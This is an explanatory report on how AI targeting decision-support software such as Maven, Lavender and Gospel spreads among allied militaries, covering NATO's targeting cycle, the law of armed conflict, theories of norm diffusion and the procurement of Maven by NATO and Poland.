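# How AI Targeting Support Spreads Among Allied Militaries, and Its Effect on Norms for the Use of Force

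## AI decision support, alliances and norms: the basics

AI targeting support is software that helps armed forces decide what to attack. It combines satellite images, intercepted calls and other intelligence to pick out vehicles, buildings or people that may be militarily important. It then ranks them, and some versions also suggest a weapon. A person then approves or refuses the strike. Journalists have reported its use in Gaza, by Israel, and in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The United States has been developing it since 2017 under Project Maven. NATO, the military alliance of 32 states, uses a related product, the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir.

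Allies share AI targeting software because they expect to fight together, and common tools make that easier. But the software comes with working practices, such as which data count as evidence, who approves a strike, how long approval takes and how many civilian deaths a plan may risk. Members of the same alliance disagree about several of these. The spread of the software can therefore affect the accepted limits on force, and researchers dispute whether it loosens or tightens them.

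The pace of recent targeting has sharpened the dispute. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) cite reports that the United States carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first twelve hours of its war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They also mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day.

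### The targeting cycle, and where software enters

Military staffs use "targeting" to mean choosing and ranking targets and matching a response to each, a broader sense than the everyday one of aiming. The response may be a bomb, radio jamming or a message. The targeting cycle is a repeated series of steps that starts with a commander's goals, continues through finding, checking and striking targets, and ends with assessing the result. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the alliance's guidance for commanders and their staffs, divides the cycle into six phases.

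The cycle starts when the North Atlantic Council, where all member governments sit, approves "target sets", the broad classes of things the force may act against. The commander's staff then write a targeting annex to the operation plan. It sets out who may approve strikes, what counts as identification, how staff estimate civilian harm and what they must archive. Software plays little part at this stage. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, think its use at this level is still mostly an aspiration, though wargaming programs may indirectly influence the goals.

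Software has far more to do in the second phase, target development. Analysts establish what an entity is, where it is and what it does for the enemy, and put it on a list of candidates. Intelligence staff check the quality of the evidence. A board chaired by the commander, with operations, intelligence and legal staff, then validates or rejects the candidate. Valid targets go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if the commander attaches conditions. Hospitals and other protected places go on a no-strike list.

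Software can do two separate jobs in targeting. The first is fusing data and detecting objects. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Palantir's MetaConstellation, which draws on satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and runs image-recognition models over them to find and follow vehicles or spot changes in terrain. The second job is proposing targets. The paper's example is Israel's Lavender, known mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. It scores individuals on phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and flags the highest scorers for possible attack. A companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings and infrastructure. Israel says that a human must approve every strike.

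In the next step, capabilities analysis, staff work out which weapon would achieve the effect and how it would harm civilians. The main product is the collateral damage estimate, for which certified analysts model the harm based on the target's position, the buildings around it, the weapon and the hour of attack. NATO has no method of its own for this and uses the American one. NATO's shared target database also derives mainly from an American database, and NATO relies on member states for several of the automated tools. Allies were therefore borrowing targeting procedure from the United States well before machine learning was involved. Companies now market AI products for the same work. Blanchard and Bruun mention a US start-up that advertised a chatbot, supposedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, to help choose munitions. They also cite commentators who think AI could improve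 civilian-harm estimates by mapping critical infrastructure.

In the fourth phase, the commander approves a prioritised target list, which serves as a formal order to the air, land and sea commands to engage. The fifth phase is mission planning and execution. Crews or operators locate the target again and confirm that it is still a military one. They then strike, or call off the strike if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected harm looks excessive. Software can track targets during this phase and send alerts. Israel's reported "Where's Daddy?" system uses mobile phone location to notify operators when a chosen person reaches a given place.

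Assessment is the last step in the targeting cycle. Staff judge the damage, track civilian casualties and recommend whether to strike again, and AI tools can compare images from before and after the strike. An error at this step carries into the next round of targeting, where it can send aircraft back to a target that is already destroyed or take a working missile battery off the target list.

When staff have weeks to prepare, they can take a target through every step, which NATO calls deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or reappear, too late for that, normally within the current 24 hours. Some of these targets have been partly developed and others not at all, so staff must finish the checks while the opportunity lasts. Both deliberate and dynamic targets may also be time-sensitive, and NATO accepts that striking time-sensitive targets may mean taking a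 higher risk. Software can save the most useful time in dynamic targeting, where review already has the least time to spare. Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a programme to link sensors, headquarters and weapons, aims to multiply dynamic strikes, according to Tollast and colleagues.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives people predictions, rankings or recommendations, while a person formally takes the decision. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts these systems by function. Descriptive systems organise data, predictive systems forecast what may happen, and prescriptive systems recommend an action. One product may do all three. Armed forces have used computerised aids for decades, but the older ones followed hand-written rules. For example, a program that calculates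 an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and anyone can check the formula. Machine-learning systems learn patterns from large sets of examples, and their users often cannot trace how an input produced a score.

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no further human action. Blanchard and Bruun confine such weapons to the execution phase of the targeting cycle, whereas decision support can be used throughout the cycle. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack, but the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if somebody believes the output and acts on it.

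That human step separates the two categories, and it can become minimal. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the selected target itself, so its category depends on the setting. Decision-support software may have no such setting, and the human step may shrink simply because officers have less and less time for each target. The general's 3,000 targets a day come to one every 29 seconds around the clock. Giving each target twenty minutes of one officer's attention would take 1,000 working hours a day, or 125 officers on eight-hour shifts. A force can assign that many officers, but the software will run whether or not it does.

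An officer with 29 seconds to review a target sees a map pin, a label and a score. She has no time to open the intercepts behind the score or ask for another image, so she can catch only a glaring mistake. She formally makes the decision, but in practice the software's ranking determines the outcome, and Blanchard and Bruun describe software used this way as a "de facto" autonomous weapon. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, pushes officers toward the same result even when they have more time, though experiments measuring it have had mixed results. Nadibaidze and colleagues conclude that having a human "in the loop" does not guarantee the quality of the human's involvement.

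There are two reasons not to overstate this risk. First, a fast attack does not prove that review was short, because staff may have examined the target months before. Tollast and colleagues attribute the pace of the Iran strikes to decades of accumulated data. A review done that early may, however, be out of date by the time of the attack. Second, the risk depends on what the program does. Wood and colleagues point out that a program summarising radio traffic and one nominating people as targets can make exactly the same error, but nomination lets the human hand over the gravest part of the judgement. A criticism of Lavender therefore does not automatically apply to a transcription tool.

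### The law and the orders

Three duties in the law of armed conflict govern every attack, whatever software the attacker uses. Distinction requires attackers to target only military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, though NATO members disagree about what counts as direct participation. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if new information shows it would be unlawful.

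"Feasible" here means practicable in the circumstances, given the information reasonably available. If an AI tool can find a family in the next building within seconds, checking for them is arguably feasible and therefore required. But AI can also shorten the decision to seconds, which leaves time for fewer checks.

Anna Rosalie Greipl notes in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out most of these rules, refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which lawyers widely take to mean human beings. She worries that software can shape their legal judgements without making any itself. For example, a system that identifies threats from the way people walk may flag a civilian who moves unusually if its training data include few disabled people, and nobody notices the error if the flag fits what the officer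 already suspects.

Rules of engagement are the orders that tell a force when and how it may use force in a particular operation. NATO's targeting guidance may be more restrictive than the law for policy reasons, but never more permissive. The North Atlantic Council authorises a permitted level of collateral damage for each operation, and individual governments often set their own. Some armies express the limit as a number of expected civilian deaths, the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". Even when an attack falls under that number, the commander must still judge whether it is proportionate, and NATO describes the collateral damage estimate as an aid to that judgement.

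Allies interpret the law differently, and NATO's doctrine records their objections. It holds that if there is doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action, "the presumption is that it is not." The United States entered a reservation in 2021, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that one might demand more certainty than combat allows. It also reserved the right to follow American doctrine when it takes part in NATO targeting. In July 2023 the Pentagon moved some way toward NATO's position, revising its Law of War Manual to have commanders presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective. The disagreement matters more once software nominates targets, because every output is a probability and so carries some doubt. Neither position sets a minimum score for treating an object as a military objective.

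Before any war begins, Article 36 of the same Protocol also obliges its parties to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare for legality. Autonomous weapons plainly fall under this rule, but Blanchard and Bruun report that it is unsettled whether decision support does. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that states should review software too if it is built into weapon platforms or influences how forces use weapons. States have not dealt with the question systematically, so a government could import a targeting system from an ally and conclude that no weapons review is required.

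### Norms, diffusion and the limits allies keep

A norm is a shared expectation about acceptable conduct, whether or not it is written into law. Nadibaidze and colleagues belong to a research project that treats norms as "standards of appropriateness" and studies how they change through practice, meaning what soldiers and officials routinely do. On that view, thirty-second reviews could become normal without any government announcing it.

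Diffusion is the spread of a tool, procedure or rule from one armed force to another. It can happen without changing a norm. For example, NATO allies have adopted an American method for estimating collateral damage, but each can still set its own limit on the harm it will accept.

Countries usually adopt an ally's system for interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to exchange data and act together. Legal interoperability is the ability of allies with different legal obligations to operate together without any of them breaching its own. Governments protect it with national caveats, which are limits a country places on the use of its forces, bases or information in a joint operation. Under NATO's doctrine, a national representative can invoke these caveats and veto that country's participation in a particular strike, but the other countries are not obliged to stop.

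Tollast and colleagues report that scholars disagree about the source of harm from AI targeting tools. Some hold that it comes from the operating procedures of the military using them, and attribute Israel's conduct in Gaza to its earlier tolerance for Palestinian civilian casualties. If they are right, a more cautious ally could adopt a similar tool and stay cautious. Others find risks inherent in the systems, chiefly speed and misplaced trust, and an ally would take on those risks by adopting the systems. Evidence from procurement, exercises and standards matters largely because it can help show which view is closer to the truth.

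### Five measures of a permissive practice

A practice is more permissive when it requires less evidence, human review, protection of civilians or accountability for a strike, or when it lets a force attack a wider range of people and things. It is more restrictive when it does the reverse.

1. Whom or what a force may strike, and on what evidence. NATO asks for "reasonable certainty" that an entity is a valid military objective. Armies differ over which sources, and how many, provide it.
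2. How long a human reviews the target, and at what rank. Authority to approve may sit with a minister, a general or a captain. Tollast and colleagues expect a large war to push most decisions down to mid-level or junior commanders, because ministers cannot follow hundreds of strikes a day.
3. How much civilian harm the force accepts, per strike and in total.
4. What the force records and discloses. NATO requires formal records of targeting decisions and of the advice behind them, especially at target development and at the commander's decision. Publishing any of it is a separate choice.
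5. How many strikes the process is built to produce. Tollast and colleagues found "automation by default, human by exception" among the strategic principles in slides from Britain's targeting organisation.

An army's limit on expected civilian deaths per strike can fall while the total its rules allow rises. Suppose an army halves its limit from ten expected deaths per strike to five, and in the same year new software raises its output from 50 strikes a day to 500. The rule for each strike is stricter, but the expected civilian deaths allowed per day rise from 500 to 2,500. An official could then accurately cite the lower limit while a critic accurately cited the higher number of strikes, and each would be leaving out half the picture.

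### One warehouse, two allies

A hypothetical case illustrates the measures. Two countries in the same coalition use the same software. It nominates a warehouse on the edge of a town as a target, with a 78 per cent probability that it is an ammunition depot, because lorries visit it at night in a pattern typical of depots. The shared estimate of expected civilian deaths is two.

| Measure | Ally A | Ally B |
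|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Score plus an independent source; doubt protects the building | Score plus one matching intercept; the officer weighs any doubt |
| Review | Colonel and legal adviser, about 40 minutes | Captain, about 90 seconds |
| Civilian harm | No expected deaths without a minister's consent | Up to five expected deaths |
| Records | Software output, reasons and legal advice on file; yearly public casualty figures | Name of approver and time; nothing public |
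| Volume | 40 targets a day | 600 targets a day |

Ally A has the nearest aircraft, so its staff review the target first. They ask for a drone, which films men unloading sacks. The building could be a food store or a disguised depot. Because A's staff can't tell which, they presume it is civilian, and A's representative vetoes the use of its aircraft. The coalition headquarters then offers the target to Ally B. A captain there approves the strike after seeing the AI system's score, an intercept that mentions deliveries, and an estimate of civilian casualties below his limit.

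Whether B broke the law depends on whether a drone check was feasible for B and whether two deaths were excessive relative to the depot's military value. But the coalition already has the footage. If the shared system shows it to the captain, it becomes information reasonably available to him, and he must take it into account. If A's drone feed is not connected, he decides in good faith with less information. Tollast and colleagues warn of this situation, in which one force sees a risk to civilians while an unconnected allied system shows the same site as a legitimate target. Closer interoperability would make B more restrictive here.

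A's caution may restrict only its own aircraft. If the lorry data came from A's satellites, A's veto does not stop its allies from using data already in the common pool, unless A attached a caveat when it shared the data.

A's practice is not always the better one. If the warehouse did hold shells, A left them for the enemy to fire the next day, and some of the practitioners Tollast and colleagues interviewed regard such delay as an unacceptable risk against opponents who ignore the rules. "Permissive" and "restrictive" describe how much a force demands before it strikes.

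The number of targets also puts pressure on A. B can review its 600 targets with two captains, while A would need fifty colonels to give 600 targets forty minutes each. A's air staff will notice that the headquarters calls B first, and may ask for B's shorter form. Or B's lawyers, after an inquiry into the warehouse, may ask for A's drone check. Each would be diffusion of a procedure, the first from B to A and the second from A to B. It would become a change of norm once officers in both militaries thought of the new routine as the proper way to do the job.

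## Theories of how shared military practice changes norms

Adopting a tool, following the rules for its use, and believing in those rules are separate steps, and an ally can take one without the next. Political scientists have theories about each step, most of them older than AI targeting software. Some explain which armed forces adopt an innovation, and others explain how a standard of conduct gains acceptance or changes when it reaches a new country. These theories lead to conflicting expectations about allies.

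### Which forces adopt, and whom they copy

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), argues that to adopt a military innovation, a force needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Costly innovations stay with rich states, but even rich states can fail to adopt innovations that require heavy reorganisation. Countries that cannot adopt an innovation can counter it, form alliances or shift toward neutrality, according to Al Jundi's magazine summary of the book.

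Ready-made targeting software lowers the first barrier, since a ministry can license it instead of developing its own. The second barrier remains, because somebody still has to put the data in order, retrain the analysts and decide who approves what. The theory therefore predicts uneven adoption, with some allies running the whole system and others receiving its output from a partner. Erik Lin-Greenberg, in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), calls them AI "haves" and "have-nots". He compares them with NATO's members in the 1999 air war over Kosovo, when many had few precision-guided bombs and a few allies did most of the work. He also expects the "haves" to shape the alliance's doctrine and norms even if they are small, as Estonia did on cyber warfare.

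The theory's second variable, an organisation's flexibility, is hard to measure. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups in his study of suicide bombing, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars of diplomacy and security, think size is a better guide. If scholars cannot agree beforehand on how adaptable a defence ministry is, the theory can explain almost any outcome afterwards. It also doesn't predict which rules militaries will adopt, since two armies equally able to run the software could set very different limits on civilian deaths.

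Imitation is a simpler explanation. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), cite the realist scholar Kenneth Waltz, who thought states learn how to behave from one another through the emulation of heroes, praise and ridicule. They also cite research suggesting that the norms of successful states spread most easily, and that some developing countries buy advanced weapons for status. On this view, smaller allies would adopt American targeting practice largely because the Americans use it.

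The most powerful countries do not always set the standard. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to let women vote, and the United States and Britain followed more than a decade later. The United States refused to join the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the ban spread anyway.

### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, campaigners they call "norm entrepreneurs" persuade a few governments to adopt a new standard. Once enough governments have done so, the norm reaches a tipping point and a "cascade" begins, in which others join quickly, often without pressure at home, because they want to gain legitimacy, conform or think well of themselves. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and stop discussing it.

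A norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. Twenty countries had accepted women's suffrage by 1930, and some 48 more accepted it over the next twenty years. The campaign against landmines had sixty supporters in May 1997 and 124 by December. The tipping point also depends on which states adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if the norm's purpose would fail without it, as a mine ban would if the producers stayed out. By analogy, if eleven of NATO's 32 members adopted a minimum review time for AI-nominated targets, it might change little unless the United States, which supplies much of the targeting procedure, adopted it too.

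Finnemore and Sikkink's model describes deliberate campaigns, so it fits restrictive norms better than permissive ones. The Red Cross can campaign for longer reviews, but it is hard to imagine a movement for shorter ones. Finnemore and Sikkink also mention scholars of European integration, who argued that people who work together on technical tasks develop habits of trust, and that their norms converge without anyone planning it. A multinational targeting cell fits that description well. The model is weaker on timing, because they acknowledge that nobody has explained why norms reach a tipping point or how to predict when one will.

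### What the receiving country does with a norm

The imitation and life cycle theories give most of the initiative to the sender. Amitav Acharya, who studies regional politics in Asia, gives it to the receiver in *How Ideas Spread* (2004). He describes "localization", in which local actors rebuild a foreign norm until it fits what they already believe. They may graft it onto an older norm, as campaigners did when they tied the ban on chemical weapons to the existing ban on poison, or prune it, keeping only the parts that suit them.

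His evidence comes from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which faced two imported proposals in the 1990s. One, derived from European ideas of common security, was to build a security forum for the wider region. ASEAN adapted the idea and set up the forum, which strengthened ASEAN's standing. The other would have let members involve themselves in each other's internal problems. It conflicted with ASEAN's rule of non-interference and led to only some weak policy instruments.

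For allies, this means that a procedure can be expected to change when another military adopts it. An army that presumes doubtful buildings to be civilian might accept a partner's approval form but add a box for a second source. An army that already allows split-second decisions in self-defence might build faster strike approvals on that rule. Jürgen Rüland's *Constructing Regionalism Domestically*, a study of Indonesian foreign policy, finds that regional organisations may grow alike in rhetoric and structure without coming to share norms. Two headquarters could likewise have identical screens and organisation charts but mean different things by "validated".

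Localization is hard to refute, however, because it covers nearly every result between full acceptance and outright refusal. Software may also be harder to adapt than a diplomatic principle, since an army may need the supplier's help to change how a program ranks targets, while a foreign ministry can quickly redraft a declaration.

### Norms that grow out of routine

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that norms can also form without anybody promoting them. They developed the argument for autonomous weapons in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), and Bode has since applied it to decision support. It goes roughly as follows:

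1. Norms include more than "fundamental" standards of right and wrong, such as human rights. There are also "procedural" norms about what works in an organisation, such as efficiency.
2. Armed forces design, test and use new systems for years before diplomats or the public debate them.
3. Repetition turns a convenient way of working into the normal one.
4. The routine then fills in the content of a vague fundamental norm. Governments may all endorse "human control", but daily use settles how much control that means.
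5. Once one force gains an advantage, others follow, for fear of falling behind enemies and allies alike.

The best evidence for theories that military practice changes norms comes from air defence. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) notes that 89 states operate air defence systems, and that designers have been handing the operator's tasks to the machine since the 1960s. Operators became supervisors with little to do until they suddenly had seconds to act. An operator may have as little as ten seconds, Bode says in Ruigrok's profile of her project, *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (2026). She links the resulting confusion to the shooting down of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and to two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Although militaries kept a person involved throughout, she concludes that states have come to treat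 a reduced form of human control as adequate, and that nobody intended this.

Her evidence on decision support is thinner and rests mostly on press reports about the American Project Maven and systems in Ukraine and Gaza. Most of what she would like to see is secret, so her team reads manufacturers' brochures, compares military systems with similar civilian ones and talks to officials at expert meetings.

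A sceptic can accept all of those observations and still deny that they reveal a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink separate norms from behaviour, because otherwise a norm could not explain behaviour. They look for a sense of "ought" in how people justify themselves. For example, when the United States explained why it had to keep landmines in Korea, the explanation was a sign that a norm against them existed. An officer who approves targets in thirty seconds may think this is wrong but do it because the headquarters is short of staff.

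International lawyers similarly hold that a custom becomes law only if states follow it widely and believe that the law requires or allows it. Bode and Huelss concede that American drone strikes met neither condition, but argue that the strikes still created a status quo that is difficult to challenge, and that a norm can shape conduct without being law. Elsewhere, Bode and Huelss (2017) cite the unrestricted submarine warfare of the Second World War, which undermined norms that states had agreed on.

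Practice can also drift a long way while the rule stays put. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence, in *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* (2025), give the example of declarations of war. States have largely stopped issuing them since 1945, yet the formal rules on declaring war have not changed to match. The three scholars separate four ways in which norms and practices interact, and each has a plausible version in a targeting cell:

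- Norm and practice support each other, and little changes. Staff review targets as the manual says.
- People depart from the norm by accident and a new pattern forms. A shift skips a check under pressure, and the next shift learns the job from them.
- People acquire a new skill that no longer matches the norm. Officers become good at rapid approval while the manual still asks for a full review.
- Somebody contests the norm openly. A government argues that the full review is out of date.

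Only the last of these produces a public argument, so a researcher who waits for one will miss the second and third. Counting minutes per target will show the change but not whether anyone accepts it. Asking the officers may not settle this either, since Bernstein and colleagues point out that UN peacekeepers often say their rules have stayed the same when outsiders see a marked change. Better evidence would be an inquiry that does not fault a thirty-second review, or a training course that teaches that thirty seconds is enough.

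### How AI strains a coalition's decisions

Unlike these theories, Lin-Greenberg's article was written with both AI and alliances in mind. He starts from the familiar fact that coalitions decide slowly. Each government has its own interests and voters, and each worries that its partners will abandon it or drag it into a war it does not want. He then identifies several ways AI makes agreement harder, three of which bear directly on targeting.

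Allies usually share finished intelligence, such as briefings that omit how the information was obtained, but AI systems need large quantities of raw images and intercepts. These can reveal how good a country's sensors are, and the receiving country may also misuse them. Lin-Greenberg writes that Turkey may have used intelligence meant for the campaign against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria. An enemy who plants false data in the least protected ally's files can also corrupt target recognition for all the allies that pool their data.

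Time pressure can also limit joint decisions. If software finds a missile launcher that will move in minutes, several governments may want a say in the response, but none will have time to give it. NATO faced a slower version of this problem in the 1970s. Its analysts had assumed that the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact would need 30 days to prepare an invasion, which gave NATO's leaders a week to decide on a response. When the analysts cut their estimate to 14 days, the leaders were left with four days. NATO responded by giving its senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures before the politicians had agreed. Later it considered letting lower-level commanders fire at incoming missiles on their own authority.

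The third strain comes from outputs that nobody can explain. A commander can ask an analyst why she thinks a lorry carries missiles, but cannot get a comparable explanation from a neural network. Allies may differ in how far they trust such outputs, so one may act on a score that another wants to check. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 survey in which 13 per cent of Japanese respondents trusted AI, against 25 per cent of Americans, 40 per cent of Poles and 43 per cent of Turks. The survey covered the public, and officers who have trained on a system may think differently.

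Lin-Greenberg presents this as a framework for later testing and includes some evidence against it. The United States and Britain agreed in 1946 to exchange raw signals intelligence continuously. In Afghanistan, NATO built a shared network for a force drawn from more than three dozen countries. He also suggests encryption methods that would let allies compute a joint result without showing each other their data. NATO's use of the Maven Smart System suggests that the obstacles did not prevent a common product, although it does not show how much raw data each member contributes.

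### Three predictions for allies

These theories support three rival predictions about what happens after allies begin to share targeting software. Take the two allies in the warehouse case, with A's 40-minute reviews by a colonel and B's 90-second reviews by a captain. Five years later, the results might look like this:

| Prediction | Ally A | Ally B |
|---|---|---|
| Loosening | Major, 5 minutes | Captain, 90 seconds |
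| Tightening | Colonel, 40 minutes | Colonel, 30 minutes |
| Divergence | Colonel, 40 minutes | Captain, 90 seconds |

**Loosening** means that allies converge on the fastest partner's standard. The argument needs four premises. First, shared software shows a target to all the allies at once, and many targets are fleeting. Second, the ally that approves a strike first carries it out, and so gains influence. Third, slower allies want to be useful, so they shorten their reviews or let more junior officers approve strikes. Fourth, after some years, their officers regard the shorter review as proper. The pressure to keep up that Bode and Huelss describe supports the third premise, as does NATO's delegation of authority in the 1970s.

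That precedent offers limited support because NATO delegated power over defensive measures, and shooting down a missile already on its way to Europe differs from bombing a building that may be a food store. Faster decisions also don't have to be less strict. A government can let a captain decide quickly while forbidding him to strike anything with a civilian nearby. A slower ally can also hire more reviewers or leave urgent targets to others. The prediction would be wrong if slower allies used the shared system through several years of rising target numbers without changing their review times, the ranks required to approve strikes, or their casualty limits.

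**Tightening** means that the strictest partner's conditions come to apply to all the joint work. Coalitions depend on things only some members can provide, such as an airbase, an overflight permit or a satellite feed, and the provider can attach conditions, including national caveats. One procedure that satisfies everybody is often easier to run than several, so the strict conditions spread to strikes they did not originally cover, and staff get used to them. Public opinion could strengthen the stricter partners' position. Lin-Greenberg cites a poll in which 72 per cent of Germans and 74 per cent of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. He thinks the German or South Korean government might refuse to let an ally use AI-enabled lethal weapons from its territory. The poll did not ask about decision support, which voters may mind less.

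A condition influences a partner only while the partner needs the support it is attached to. If B has its own aircraft and data, a refusal like A's over the warehouse may only teach B's planners to leave A out from the start. Even when B complies, it may do so only to keep its access. Two findings would be strong evidence against tightening. One is that the share of strikes under the strict conditions shrinks as partners find ways around them. The other is that B immediately returns to 90 seconds when it operates alone, which would mean the alliance had changed B's conduct but not its norm.

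**Divergence** means that militaries share tools but keep separate rules. Its supporters can argue that each government remains responsible for its own attacks and answers to its own courts and voters. They can add that the important limits are in national orders, not in the software, and that a well-designed program lets each user set its own thresholds. Recipients drop parts of what they import, as Acharya found in Southeast Asia. NATO members already share the American method for estimating civilian harm while keeping their own rules.

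The problem with this argument is that the software affects the officer's decision before the national rule does, because it determines which buildings she sees, in what order and with what score. Two armies may keep different manuals while their officers, working from the same ranked list at the same pace, make nearly the same decisions. Unchanged manuals are therefore poor evidence for divergence. Convergence in daily work would be evidence against divergence, for example if both armies came to reject the same small share of nominated targets after about the same number of minutes.

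Each of the three predictions may hold for some measures and not others. Allies could converge on faster reviews, accept the strictest partner's rules on record-keeping because that partner hosts the database, and keep separate limits on civilian deaths.

### An effect of the alliance, or of the threat?

If review times fall in several allied armies, the alliance may have played no part. Armies that face the same drones and missiles may all speed up for the same reason, whether or not they share anything. In air defence, for example, militaries turned to automation because they doubted that people could react fast enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles. Bode names the Russian AK-630M, the French Crotale and the American Phalanx as ship-mounted guns or missiles with fully automatic tracking and targeting. Moscow arrived at much the same design as Paris and Washington, though it was not allied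 with either.

To test whether an alliance changes its members' practice, researchers can compare them with states outside the alliance that face a similar threat. Suppose the average target review falls from 40 minutes to 15 in allied armies, and from 40 to 25 in comparable armies outside the alliance. The threat then accounts for about 15 minutes of the change, and the alliance for at most the other ten. Some of that ten-minute difference may come from the software, if allies bought a product that the others did not. Some may exist because the governments that joined already wanted faster strikes. Researchers would need review times from before the software arrived, and armies rarely publish them.

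Where figures are missing, timing can help show why a country's rules changed. Finland had a long border with Russia both before and after it joined NATO in 2023, so a change in Finnish targeting rules soon after accession would point to the alliance as the cause, although Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine a year earlier complicates the comparison.

The history of women's suffrage suggests another way to judge whether outside influence is changing a norm. Before 1930, no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from its own suffrage movement. Many countries later did so without that pressure, which researchers took as a sign that outside influence had become the stronger cause. The military equivalent would be an ally that shortens its reviews even though it has no exposed border and expects few urgent targets.

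A common threat explains why two armies both want faster approval, but not why they use the same form, the same five confidence levels and the same exception for vehicles near a bridge. Those similarities suggest that one copied the other or that both bought from the same company. Internal papers could show why the armies adopted these practices. A legal memo that justifies a shorter review by the speed of enemy missiles supports the threat explanation, while one that cites a partner's practice, or the fear of being left out of joint strikes, supports the alliance explanation.

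## The procurement record: Maven in NATO and its member states

Contracts have dates, prices and signatories, so they are firmer evidence of how a tool spreads among allies than most of what armed forces publish. The best-documented case is Maven, which the United States began as Project Maven in 2017. By the end of 2026, the Pentagon had made Palantir's Maven Smart System its core military software, NATO's operational command was using it, and Poland had signed for a national version. France and Germany were working on their own systems.

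### What Maven does for a targeting staff

A headquarters usually keeps satellite images, radar tracks, drone video and the positions of its own units in separate systems. Maven connects these systems and shows their data on one map. In *Czar czy czort?*, an article for the Polish weekly Polityka, Świerczyński (2026) describes a command post where the map is detailed enough to show single trees in a border forest. As the software identifies approaching enemy forces, it marks them with red points and symbols and records what each target is, where it is going and how urgently it should be destroyed. The software also has data on the army's own positions and supplies, so it can suggest the best way to fight.

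Maven therefore supports several stages of the targeting cycle. It detects and classifies objects during target development, ranks them before the commander approves a list, and proposes a response as part of capabilities analysis. The official account of the Polish version, quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026), lists help with designating targets among its functions. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by NCIA, the NATO agency that buys the alliance's information systems, mentions targeting alongside intelligence, planning and faster decisions, and says the software runs large language models and other kinds of AI.

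Much of this work has nothing to do with choosing targets. Świerczyński mentions add-ons for logistics, supply and evacuation. An officer who uses Maven to route fuel lorries may never see a target list, so the number of people with access is a poor guide to how many strikes the software influences.

### From the Pentagon to NATO

NCIA completed the purchase of Maven on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations from its headquarters, SHAPE. The process took six months from when NATO first set out what it needed, which NCIA counts among the fastest purchases in the alliance's history. NCIA expected the command to start using the system within 30 days. Staff began training on it in August 2025, according to *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026), which calls it NATO's first AI-enabled command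 software.

Maven reached full operational capability at NATO on 22 June 2026, nearly fifteen months after the purchase. Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, published by the defence publisher Janes, that it had also gained full security accreditation for classified networks. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, said this allowed its use "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". David also said that in 2025 more than 50 applications were built in the system and deployed across the force. The system supports models from several companies, including Mistral AI of France and Meta of the United States.

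Americans have had a large part in this. David runs the task force, and NATO's top commander, US Air Force General Alexus Grynkewich, has praised Maven publicly. He said he had "yet to find anything" that combined such diverse data as flexibly, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. He may well be right, and other officials told Reuters that Europe has no equivalent, but he comes from the military that relies on Maven most. His position shows one way Maven can spread without a sales campaign, because officers who serve in both American and NATO posts bring their preferences with them.

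### Poland's contract

Poland's defence ministry signed a five-year contract for Maven, worth about $300 million, on 27 November 2026. The term begins only when the army's cyber command has put the system into operation, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Experts criticize Poland’s deal with Palantir* (2026), so it will run until late 2031 at the earliest. The Polish version will be called Saturn and will work on open and classified networks.

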